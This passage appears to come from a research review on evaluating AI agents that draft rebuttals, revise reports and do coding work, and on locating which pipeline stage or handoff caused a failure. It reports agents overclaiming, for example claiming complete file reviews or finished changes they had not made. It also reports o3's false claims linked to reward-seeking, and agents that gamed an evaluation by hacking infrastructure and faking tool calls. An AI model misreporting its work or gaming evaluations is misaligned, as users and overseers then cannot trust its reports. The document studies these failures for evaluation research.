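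Chen and Gurevych estimate that checking costs less than three cents per EMNLP paper, or about $29 for all 1,050, so cost is no obstacle. False alarms would be a bigger problem because they would take up people's time. If sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, an average ICLR paper would receive about three flags, one of them false. That seems tolerable if the flags are only reminders, but they would be a poor basis for sanctions.

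Nobody has yet tested the checklist at a conference to see how authors respond, and Chen and Gurevych acknowledge that authors might make vaguer promises. Reviewers may discourage this, since *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) found that replies rated as weak were shorter and less specific, with promises such as "we will try this in the camera-ready". Authors might also improve their checklist answers without improving the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an AI tool that gave authors feedback on a 15-question checklist at NeurIPS. Of the 39 authors who changed their justifications before resubmitting to the tool, 35 changed more than six. Over half of the changed answers at least doubled in length, but this doesn't show that anyone changed the manuscript.

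### When an AI system writes the reply

AI tools can now draft both the reply to reviewers and the revision, although *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that models' revisions of 12 ICLR papers were still well behind the authors' own. An AI-drafted reply may commit the authors to work they never agreed to do.

RebuttalAgent, which Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Paper2Rebuttal*, is designed to prevent this by planning before it writes. Its agents split the reviews into separate concerns and gather evidence for each from the paper and, if necessary, from other literature. The plan for each concern separates points the authors can answer with existing material from those that require new work, and puts the new work on a to-do list. A checker examines the plan for consistency and "commitment safety", which the paper explains as making sure that a concession to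 one reviewer doesn't contradict the overall position. The authors can then edit the plan before another agent writes the letter, with instructions to put "TBD" wherever a result doesn't exist yet.

The to-do list is useful to a later stage because it records the work the authors still have to do. But the evaluation measures the quality of replies and doesn't check whether promised changes appear in the revised paper. An LLM judge scored replies from 0 to 5 on nine criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, RebuttalAgent averaged 4.23, compared with 3.85 for the same model writing directly. Removing the checkers changed no criterion by more than 0.06 points, so the scores give little evidence that the checks matter. The checks may still prevent unrealistic promises, which this test could not detect.

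The scoring rules may even encourage such promises. A reply can score 4 out of 5 for constructiveness by detailing at least three improvements, and no criterion covers whether the authors could make them. However, promises without evidence get low marks on another criterion, which limits the effect.

A smaller test with human authors is more relevant. Nine researchers rated replies to 33 review comments on their own papers, after the real rebuttal period had ended. RebuttalAgent with Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.33 out of 5 on faithfulness and argumentation, compared with 2.88 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Authors know what they can and can't do, so they are well placed to notice an unrealistic commitment. But the score also covers the quality of the argument, and the paper doesn't report commitments separately.

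The paper's examples show why an author needs to check the plan. In one, a reviewer comments that a theoretical section is unclear. The model working alone promises to move some definitions and add a summary box, while RebuttalAgent's plan contains seven tasks, including new plots, correlations and robustness tests. In another, the to-do list includes calculating the correlation between two quantities, but the plan's summary already gives a strong correlation of "r > 0.9". If the letter-writing agent copied that number, the reply would contain the result of an analysis nobody had run.

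The instructions for the letter also conflict. One rule forbids invented results and requires "TBD" instead, while the next refers to speculative experimental data marked with an asterisk. The second rule may be left over from an earlier version, but an agent that follows it could still invent results.

### Starting from the authors' real changes

Ruan and Gurevych instead give the model the changes that the authors intend to make. Their dataset, Re3Align, links reviewers' comments and authors' replies to sentence-level edits between the original and revised papers. It covers 679 EMNLP papers and 2,715 from the journal PeerJ, with 15,521 linked sets of comment, reply and edits.

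At EMNLP, 1,933 of 2,108 pairs of comment and reply (92%) link to at least one edit. This is not a fulfilment rate, because many replies contain no promise and the researchers designed the matching to include doubtful edits rather than miss real ones. In a manual check, 14% of the linked edits at EMNLP and 29% at PeerJ were not relevant to the comment. A relevant edit may also do less than the authors promised. But Re3Align contains both versions of each paper, so it could support a better audit than one based only on the final text.

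Ruan and Gurevych used 48 EMNLP cases to test REspGen, a system that drafts replies to reviewers from whatever the authors supply. They treated the authors' real edits as the planned revisions. When five models drafted replies without seeing these edits, the replies stated only 2–5% of the facts in them. (The published table gives 30% for Phi-4, but its three shares then add up to 127%, so this is almost certainly a misprint for 3%.) When the models received the edited sentences as rough notes, the replies stated 51–70% of the facts. This fell to 36–50% when the models also received the surrounding paragraphs and passages from the original paper. With the extra context, the replies were better grounded overall but left out more of what the authors planned to do.

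REspGen can also revise its drafts using feedback from REspEval, a set of more than 20 measures of a reply's quality. The feedback made replies more convincing to the LLM judge, but in all five models it lowered the share of statements supported by the supplied material.

| Model | Supported statements, before → after feedback | Convincingness (0 to 1), before → after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 67% → 49% | 0.61 → 0.73 |
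| Qwen3 | 72% → 58% | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% → 66% | 0.50 → 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% → 73% | 0.63 → 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 72% | 0.62 → 0.68 |

An unsupported statement can still be true. Only 46% of the statements in the human authors' replies had support in the same material, because authors know things about their work that are not in the paper. When the feedback asks for more statistics or examples and the authors have supplied none, a model without this knowledge can leave the gap, invent the details or promise to add them later. REspEval doesn't count new promises, so it is unknown how many of the added statements commit the authors to work they never planned.

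## When an AI system says it has made a change, has it?

An assistant that revises a report usually produces a new draft and a separate message about what it changed. It may base the message on the reviewer's request or its own plan, without comparing the old and new drafts. Unless other software makes that comparison, nothing ensures that the message matches the new draft.

Suppose the assistant tells the reviewer of the breast-cancer screening report that it has labelled the detection figure with the MASAI analysis it comes from. This could mislead the reviewer in four ways:

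- **Not made.** The new draft still has no label.
- **Partly made.** The main text has the label, but the same figure in the summary does not.
- **Made, but damaging something else.** The label is there, but the rewritten paragraph has lost the words "not significant" from the interval-cancer result.
- **Made, but later undone.** The second draft has the label. The third draft, which answers a request to shorten the text, does not.

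Checking only the label would miss the damage to the other result, and checking only the second draft would miss the later loss. If the change was feasible, all four are handoff failures.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, documents a case where a reported change was missing from the delivered version. In one run, GPT-5.5's final report described new input handling and validation in a program file. The agent had added input handling of this kind in its fourth version, but the benchmark delivers the version that scored highest in development, which was the third. In that version, the file was still identical to the original.

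### One request, several changes

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five deep research agents could revise their own reports. It used 266 questions, each with an expert-written list of points that a good report should cover. An LLM judge scored each point as absent (0), partly covered (0.5) or fully covered (1).

A language model played the user and wrote the feedback. Content feedback asked for one missing point, and format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or shorter sentences. In a third condition, self-reflection, the agent received only an instruction to reflect on and revise its report.

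Two measures describe the result:

incorporation rate = requested points fully covered after revision ÷ requested points

break rate = previously covered points whose score fell ÷ previously covered points.

For format feedback, the incorporation rate is the share of requests that the agent followed, according to the judge. The break rate counts points that fell from full to partial coverage as well as points that were deleted.

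| Agent | Content request: made | Content request: break rate | Format request: made | Format request: break rate | Self-reflection: break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

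On average, the agents made more than 90% of the requested edits. They also damaged 16–28% of previously covered content, depending on the agent, when averaged over all three kinds of feedback. For content requests alone, they damaged 24–39%.

A report can therefore get worse even when the incorporation rate is high. Suppose a draft covers 10 of 14 points and the user asks for one of the missing four. At the average rates for content requests, the revision adds about 0.9 of a point and damages about three of the 10 already covered. Overall coverage fell after content requests for every agent except DR Tulu, on all three of the question sets that the researchers combined.

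Damage after format requests is the clearest sign of a fault, because these requests gave the agents no reason to change the content. In one example, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The revised passage has livelier sentences, but it lacks the original's final paragraph, including the point that early revenue came mainly from government contracts. It also adds a reference to financial records and travel logs.

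The judge seems reliable when it reports damage. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 points that it had marked as covered in the first draft and damaged in the second, and they agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts on each draft. However, they could see the verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement. The sample also can't show how much damage the judge missed.

### Lost citations and undone edits

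Revision also weakened citation support. Before a content request, OpenAI's agent made about 29 cited claims per report, and the cited pages supported 21 of them. Afterwards it made 23, and the cited pages supported 11. The supported share fell from 70% to 50%, so the agent did more than remove some citations and leave the rest intact.

Perplexity's agent lost the most citations. After self-reflection, 68% of its reports had none. The average number of cited claims fell from about 126 to 25, and the average number of those that were supported fell from 96 to 9.

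The evaluation also included a handoff, because a small model summarised each cited page before the judge checked the claim. A detail missing from the summary could make a good citation look bad, so the true support rates may be higher. This affects the comparison between drafts less, since both went through the same process.

Chen and colleagues then continued to a fourth draft on 75 questions, with a new content request after each draft. The agents still carried out about 90% of the latest requests, but the share of all requests so far that remained satisfied fell. For Perplexity's agent, it fell from 90% in the second draft to 66% in the fourth, after three requests. If the agent satisfied the newest request 90% of the time, only about 54% of the two earlier ones were still satisfied, although the agent could still read them.

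Coverage rose and the break rate fell as the number of requested points increased. A reviewer with five comments may therefore get better results by sending them all at once, since each further round of revision could break earlier fixes.

The researchers also tried two remedies on the OpenAI and DR Tulu agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan. In the other, a separate model with web search, rather than the research agent, made the revision.

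| OpenAI's agent | No remedy | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break rate, content request | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| Break rate, format request | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Change in citation support, content request (points) | −22.2 | −26.3 | −30.4 |

Both remedies prevented much of the damage from content requests but did little for format requests, and citation support fell further than before. For DR Tulu, the separate reviser also reduced damage from content requests and worsened citation support. An editor can keep the substance of a sentence while separating it from its source, so the reviser would look successful if only coverage were tested.

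All five agents use models that are now old. The researchers also tested o3-deep-research, a stronger OpenAI agent, on ten questions and found a break rate of 19.1% after content requests. This suggests that the problem persists in a stronger model, but the test is too small to show how much it shrinks.

### Feedback on the research instead of the text

Asking an agent to add a missing point may not fix the weakness in its research that caused the omission. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents feedback on how they had done the research. A language model compared the criteria a report met with those it missed, inferred the likely gaps in the research, and recommended what to investigate. For example, it might advise using a company's quarterly filings instead of annual figures from another website,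 but the agent had to find the numbers itself.

The researchers ran three models in LangChain's research system on 50 tasks. Each model wrote a report and revised it twice with this feedback.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First revision: unmet criteria gained | 34.8% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| First revision: met criteria lost | 14.5% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Second revision: unmet criteria gained | 27.5% | 27.2% | 31.5% |
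| Second revision: met criteria lost | 18.6% | 23.6% | 9.0% |
| Second revision: cited addresses kept | 37.2% | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Second revision: five-word sequences kept | 6.6% | 1.8% | 26.7% |

The earlier study, in which agents made over 90% of requested edits, counted only the points the user had asked for. Sabharwal and colleagues counted every unmet criterion, including those not mentioned in the feedback, so the gains of 35–40% do not mean that their agents followed feedback less well.

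The first guided revision raised every model's overall score by 8–15 points. Self-reflection without guidance changed the scores by less than 3 points, because the agents stopped meeting about as many criteria as they started meeting. The second guided revision was less useful. GPT-4.1 met 219 new criteria but stopped meeting 281 others, and its score fell by 5 points.

LangChain's system repeats the research and rewrites the whole report at each turn, so a correct passage survives only if the model happens to reproduce it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the most text and citations and lost the fewest criteria, which fits this explanation. However, three models are too few to establish it, and DeepSeek also searched far more than the others.

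For the two GPT models, reports that already scored well tended to get worse at the second revision. Sabharwal and colleagues suggest that these reports had more to lose. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because a system that starts afresh each time is likely to follow an unusually good draft with a more ordinary one.

One GPT-4.1 report shows how a correction can damage other results. The task was to analyse how efficiently the exchange operator CME Group generates cash. After being advised to use quarterly filings, the agent found a missing cash-flow figure for early 2024. But it also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note from the list of debts. The report's score fell from 14.0 to 10.1 out of 100.

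Revising a scientific paper is harder still, because reviewers often ask for new experiments. *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReviseBench, which compares AI revisions with the authors' own camera-ready versions. The AI revisions won less than 10% of comparisons. Their problems included changes that were too small, which can mean a requested change was only partly made, and possibly fabricated data, which can mean it was not made at all.

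A win rate measures the quality of the whole paper, so it doesn't show what share of the requested changes the models made. The authors' versions are also an imperfect standard for this, since authors don't make every change they promise reviewers either.

### Claims to have read every file

The studies of deep research agents graded the revised reports, not the agents' statements about their revisions. The best evidence on whether such statements are accurate comes mostly from coding agents, because software records what those agents do.

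In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review every file in a folder and say how they had scoped the review. Three of the five scenarios involved code, one involved turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and one involved checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a scenario fitted within each model's context window, so no model had to skip any for lack of space.

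The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. An LLM judge then compared the agent's account with this record.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
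| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. They gave misleading accounts in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with misleading accounts ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus gave misleading accounts in 36% of all its runs. In the others, it either read something from every file or admitted that it had not.

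The test for whether an agent had read a file was lenient. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, which means many of the reviews that passed were superficial.

Runs that left files unread missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the folders. Runs that read from every file missed 32% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and those that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%. The false claims did not cause the misses, but they gave users no reason to look again.

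Some agents split the review among subagents, which adds a handoff. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to do this increased the share of runs that covered every file. But 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A coordinating agent may not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

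These percentages do not estimate rates in ordinary work. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### False claims in everyday work reports

A sample of real conversations gives a better idea of ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents gave developers working on public software projects. They checked each report against the record of what the agent had done before writing it. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

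Although 37% of reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, the rate per claim was lower. The researchers also tested software for detecting these claims on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and the published accuracy figures imply that 484 of them (21%) were false or unsupported. If those 484 had been spread at random, about 73% of reports would have contained at least one, so the problems were concentrated in a minority of reports.

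To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent made only part of a change. It replaced the text field in a form with a dropdown and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text fields.

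Another 8% misattributed real work, crediting it to the wrong source, object or version. One agent fixed a software release process and reported that the fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes). The project had merged the PR more than an hour before the fix existed, so the fix was not in the version the user was asking about.

These shares cover only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the true mix could be different. A missing feature is easy to notice when the program fails, but a wrong explanation of the cause may go unchallenged.

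The detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, found 421 of the 484 bad claims and wrongly flagged 42 good ones. When the researchers just asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it found 289 and wrongly flagged 78. Both setups had access to the agent's work record, but the detector also had a list of the kinds of mistake to look for and instructions to compare each claim with the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share some errors.

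In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a builder's final report as unsupported only if the builder's own work record contradicted it. This was true of 6 of 42 reports on creating a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one, or 15% overall. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion, so 22.5% of those were unsupported.

One of the nine involved an agent for writing research reports. Qwen3.6, which built the agent, reported that it was complete and validated and that all citations resolved. One round earlier, the judge had given both test reports 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

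None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. Such admissions may therefore be more trustworthy than claims of success, but with only 21 reports, the true rate of contradiction could be as high as about 13%.

The agents that the builders delivered also made false claims when they ran. In tasks that added features to existing products, 13 of 33 delivered agents (39%) made at least one false claim across six cases. If cases were independent, a false-claim rate of about 8% per case would produce that 39%, so it is not comparable with the 15% for final reports.

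### From code to research reports

Complaints from users suggest that these mistakes also occur outside benchmarks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts to classify 23 ways agents fail people who delegate work to them. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. Other categories include stopping before the task is complete, departing from an agreed plan and making changes the user did not request.

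The taxonomy is evidence that these kinds of failure exist, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. False accounts of completed actions made up 679 of the 6,623 failures that software identified in the posts (10.3%), but people post about unusual and frustrating experiences. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it. They left out communities devoted to research and writing agents, which they found too small and inactive to include.

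The survey participants generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they rated false reports of completed work among the most serious and hardest to notice. One participant had stopped trusting an agent's summary of its changes and always reviewed the actual changes instead.

Some of the evidence from coding probably transfers to research writing. In both, the agent reports on its work separately from doing it, and can mistake a plan, a partial edit or an old version for the finished product. Reviewing a folder of documents is also similar to reviewing a set of papers, so a claim to have read every paper deserves the same caution.

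The rates are less likely to transfer to research reports. Developers often make small edits and keep a line-by-line record of them, and a program may visibly fail if a change is missing. A research agent may rewrite the whole report, which makes unintended changes more likely and harder to find, and no test fails if the words "not significant" disappear. But a request to add one sentence is easier to satisfy than many programming tasks. To measure the rate for research reports, an evaluator would need the request, both drafts and the agent's statement about the revision.

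### False reports without intent to deceive

When an agent's statement contradicts its record, the statement is wrong, but this doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. For this reason, Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent may have lost track of which version it delivered, repeated a subagent's mistake or assumed that a successful command had produced the intended result. The misreported experimental numbers described earlier may have similar causes.

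Training may also encourage false claims. If graders see only the final answer, confidently claiming completion can earn a higher reward than admitting a gap. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The training tasks may also have been easy enough that the model always finished them. Its claims of completion would then have been accurate throughout training, and the habit of making them could persist when the tasks became harder.

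Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are difficult to explain as mistakes. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, so their conduct is a poor guide to why an ordinary file review contains a false claim.

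OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Even so, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading accounts in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Without a result for o3 on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the training helped, but the GPT-5.6 models were still far from reliable at admitting that a review was incomplete.

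## How can an evaluator tell which handoff failed?

A score for a finished report combines the losses from every stage and handoff into one number. Suppose a report should make 100 claims, each needing a particular source. The system retrieves the right source for 80 claims and uses it correctly for 60, so the report scores 60%. A system that retrieves the right source for only 60 claims but uses it correctly every time would get the same score.

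| System | Right source retrieved | Source correctly used | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Weak search | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Weak use of sources | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The conditional rate is the share of retrieved sources that the system used correctly, here 60/80. It shows how much each repair could gain:

- perfect retrieval with the same use: 100 × 0.75 = 75 correct claims
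- perfect use with the same retrieval: 80 × 1 = 80 correct claims
- both: 100 correct claims.

Repairing retrieval alone gains 15 claims and repairing use alone gains 20. The other 5 need both repairs, because the search misses their sources and the system would misuse those sources even if it had them.

Good scores for separate stages can also hide a failure between them. Suppose the search stage finds 80% of sources, and the drafting stage uses a source correctly 95% of the time when an evaluator hands it the right page. Based on these scores, an evaluator would expect 76 correct claims out of 100, but the pipeline delivers 60. In the pipeline, unlike in either stage's test, the drafting stage has to pick the right note from many similar ones, and that note may have lost a qualifier.

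*A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* describes a case from a 2026 study by Leung and colleagues. A search found the correct passage, but a ranking step placed it below the cutoff, so it never reached the model that wrote the answer. A test of the search alone would count this as a success. To locate the loss, an evaluator needs the lists of passages from before and after the cutoff.

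### Scoring a stage on what it received

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, provided an early model of conditional scoring. They studied systems in which a retriever finds passages and a generator, a language model, answers from them. A model splits a reference answer into separate claims, then checks which of these appear in the passages and which in the system's answer. Two measures separate the stages:

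claim recall = reference claims in the passages ÷ all reference claims

context utilization = reference claims in both the passages and the answer ÷ reference claims in the passages.

Ru and colleagues combined two retrievers with four generators and tested them on 4,162 questions. The table shows the averages for GPT-4.

| | BM25 retriever | E5-Mistral retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | 74.0% | 83.5% |
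| Context utilization | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Reference claims in the answer | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Answer claims that are wrong but come from a relevant passage | 26.2% | 28.9% |

By the arithmetic above, the second system would produce about 60% of the reference claims with perfect retrieval and about 84% with perfect use of the passages it already retrieves. This calculation assumes that context utilization stays the same as retrieval improves. The data support that assumption over a modest range: when claim recall rose by 9.5 points, context utilization changed by at most 1.4 points for any generator.

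But all four generators also took more wrong claims from relevant passages when they had the better retriever. Context utilization can't detect this, because it counts only reference claims that the answer includes or omits. An evaluator needs a separate measure for wrong claims taken from relevant passages.

Conditional scoring needs a reference answer and a record of what each stage received. Even with both, it can mislead. The sources a search misses may be harder to use than the ones it finds. If the system would use only half of the 20 missing sources correctly, perfect retrieval would give 70 correct claims instead of 75. A generator may also produce a claim from its training data, which then counts as used even though the passage made no difference.

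Grading errors can lead an evaluator to attribute a loss to the wrong part of the pipeline. If a judge mistakes five pages on the right topic for the right sources, the search appears to find 85 sources and the conditional rate falls to 71%. The evaluator would then blame the handoff for five failures of the search.

The same method works for longer chains. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studies a planner that generates several candidate plans. It tests whether a correct plan is among the candidates, whether that plan passes a structural check, and whether the system selects it. Each test includes only the cases that passed the previous one.

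### Replacing one stage's output

A more direct test replaces one stage's output with a correct version and runs the rest of the pipeline as usual. In the 100-claim example, an evaluator would give the drafting stage the correct sources for all 100 claims. If 75 claims came out correct, the conditional estimate would hold. If only 68 did, the sources that were originally missing would be harder to use than the others.

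Replacement can also divide the loss at a handoff between the notes and the stage that drafts from them. Suppose expert-written notes on the 80 retrieved sources raise the number of correct claims from 60 to 72. The original notes then account for 12 of the 20 lost claims, and the drafting stage loses the other 8 even with good notes. The experiment described earlier, which gave AI-Q's main agent extracts from cited pages instead of notes, was only a partial test of this kind because nobody had checked that the extracts contained everything the agent needed.

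The main obstacle is that someone has to produce a correct output for every stage tested. Expert notes may also be clearer than any automated stage could write, so the gain from using them is an upper limit on what a better note-taker would achieve.

The order of repairs affects the credit each one receives. If the evaluator repairs retrieval first, that repair gains 15 claims and the later repair of use gains 25. In the opposite order, each repair gains 20. The five claims that need both repairs always count towards the second repair, so a fair report gives results for both orders.

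A failed run may also succeed on a second attempt with nothing corrected, because a language model's output varies between runs. An evaluator therefore needs several reruns with the replacement and several without it. If half of the uncorrected reruns succeed, a single success with the replacement is weak evidence that the replacement fixed the failure.

### Planting a known error

Fault injection does the opposite, damaging a correct output. Its big advantage is that the evaluator controls the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to occur in a live system.

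*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a general version for multi-agent systems. It has 15 types of fault and three ways to introduce them: changing an agent's instructions, rewriting its output before the next agent receives it, and misdirecting messages. One fault removes a constraint from a plan. Another removes words of uncertainty, such as "likely", which is close to dropping "not significant" from a note.

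The overall measure is the share of tasks the system still solves with a planted fault, out of those it solves without one. Three further measures describe what happens during a run. For example, if an evaluator plants a fault in 100 runs, the agents might react to it in 60, correct it in 45 of those and complete the task in 36.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reacted to the fault | 60/100 | 60% |
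| The reaction corrected it | 45/60 | 75% |
| The task succeeded after a reaction | 36/60 | 60% |

The pipeline needs better detection for the 40 runs without a reaction and better repair for the 15 failed corrections. The gap between 45 and 36 suggests that some damage had already spread or that something else went wrong.

The overall measure can make a fault look more harmful than it is. Jia and colleagues ran each task once without a fault to find the tasks each system could solve. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each task, a second run without a fault would solve only about 80% of the tasks that the first run solved. A fault with no effect would therefore appear to reduce success by about 20%.

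Some planted faults also test something other than recovery. In one test, the researchers told a checking agent to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then put errors in that output. The system kept 6% of its successes with GPT-5 and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction not to check, so its low score partly measures obedience.

Fault injection also can't show how often a fault occurs in normal use. An error that enters 1% of notes and survives 80% of the time reaches 0.8% of claims. An error that enters 10% of notes and survives only 20% of the time reaches 2%. The second error looks milder in an injection test but affects more claims, so the evaluator needs to count errors that occur without injection too.

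### Labelling the first decisive error

The remaining design starts from records of failed runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

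This definition describes an experiment, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the labels come from reading the logs. No one corrected the step and reran the task. The three annotators spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

The definition also assumes that every step after the corrected one goes well. Suppose a note names the wrong MASAI analysis and the draft separately drops "not significant". Correcting the note would fix the report only if the drafting error also disappeared, but the definition still attributes the whole failure to the note. Labeling each claim separately would be better for research reports, since a report with forty claims can have several unrelated errors and no single step that caused them all.

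Other benchmarks define the error differently. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. At a handoff, the label goes to the instruction if it already contained the error and the recipient followed it, or to the recipient if the recipient departed from a correct instruction. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which may be much later.

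*AgentHallu* (2026) sets a narrower task, which is to identify the step that caused a hallucination and explain why. Its categories distinguish errors in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and interaction with people. *DisasterBench* (2026) finds the first point of failure in plans for disaster-response software. Each tool has fixed types of input and output, so the benchmark can separate a wrong tool, a wrong setting or a wrong connection from the errors that follow. A literature review has many acceptable plans, so the first departure from a reference plan may not be a mistake.

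If the records are structured enough, a fixed rule can replace the annotator. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), one AI agent builds another to handle customer support. If the support agent lacks a rule it needs, the failure counts against the builder. If it has the rule but never asks for a decisive detail, the failure counts against the support agent. Because the missing rule is checked first, the failure counts only against the builder when both problems occur.

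### How often do current methods find the right step?

Researchers now use language models to read failed runs and name the responsible agent and step. The table compares the best results in the original Who&When paper with results from August to November 2026.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in the original paper (May 2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
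| Who&When | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The methods have improved a great deal on Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step uses information from earlier ones, then traces suspected errors through that map. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and uses recorded handoffs and repeated details to choose which steps to examine closely. Neither study tested the other's method, and they used different models, so the gap between their results doesn't show which method is better.

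Run length probably explains part of the lower scores on LongRCA. With GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA found the exact step in 54.8% of Who&When's shorter runs, which average about 9 steps, and 29.3% of its longer ones, which average 52. LongRCA's runs average 156 steps. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that model judges tend to settle on a plausible diagnosis early and leave evidence in long records unexamined. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, which may contribute to the lower scores.

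Naming the right role on LongRCA is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common role for each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, only 11 points below RCTA. People also find the task hard. Two annotators labelling the same run agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs of labels, the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but some of the automated methods' answers that still count as errors may be defensible.

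Being off by one step matters more when diagnosing handoffs than in most debugging. When Deng and colleagues simply gave GLM-5.2 each complete Who&When record, it named the exact step 17.9% of the time but came within one step 46.7% of the time. Neighbouring steps can be the sender and receiver in a handoff, so an answer that is off by one may help a developer find the right part of a log but can also lead them to mistake a handoff failure for a stage failure.

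Tracing the path of an error is harder still. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-MFA* on 270 failed runs by agents that use screens or simulated physical environments. No setup scored above 41.1 out of 100 for locating the source of the error. The setup with the best overall score got 15.0 for identifying the later events the error affected and 2.9 for identifying the links between them. Strict matching against the reference labels lowers these last two scores, but an evaluator of handoffs most needs to know those links.

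A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a repair. When Zhao, Gu and colleagues gave five models the correct location and type of each error, the models recovered 30.9% of the failed runs on average. Adding the evidence and the path of the error raised this to 31.9%. Diagnoses can still help improve a system before its next task. Deng and colleagues used theirs to revise an agent's written instructions, and the agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6–15 points higher than with the original method of revision.

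### Planted errors that are too easy to find

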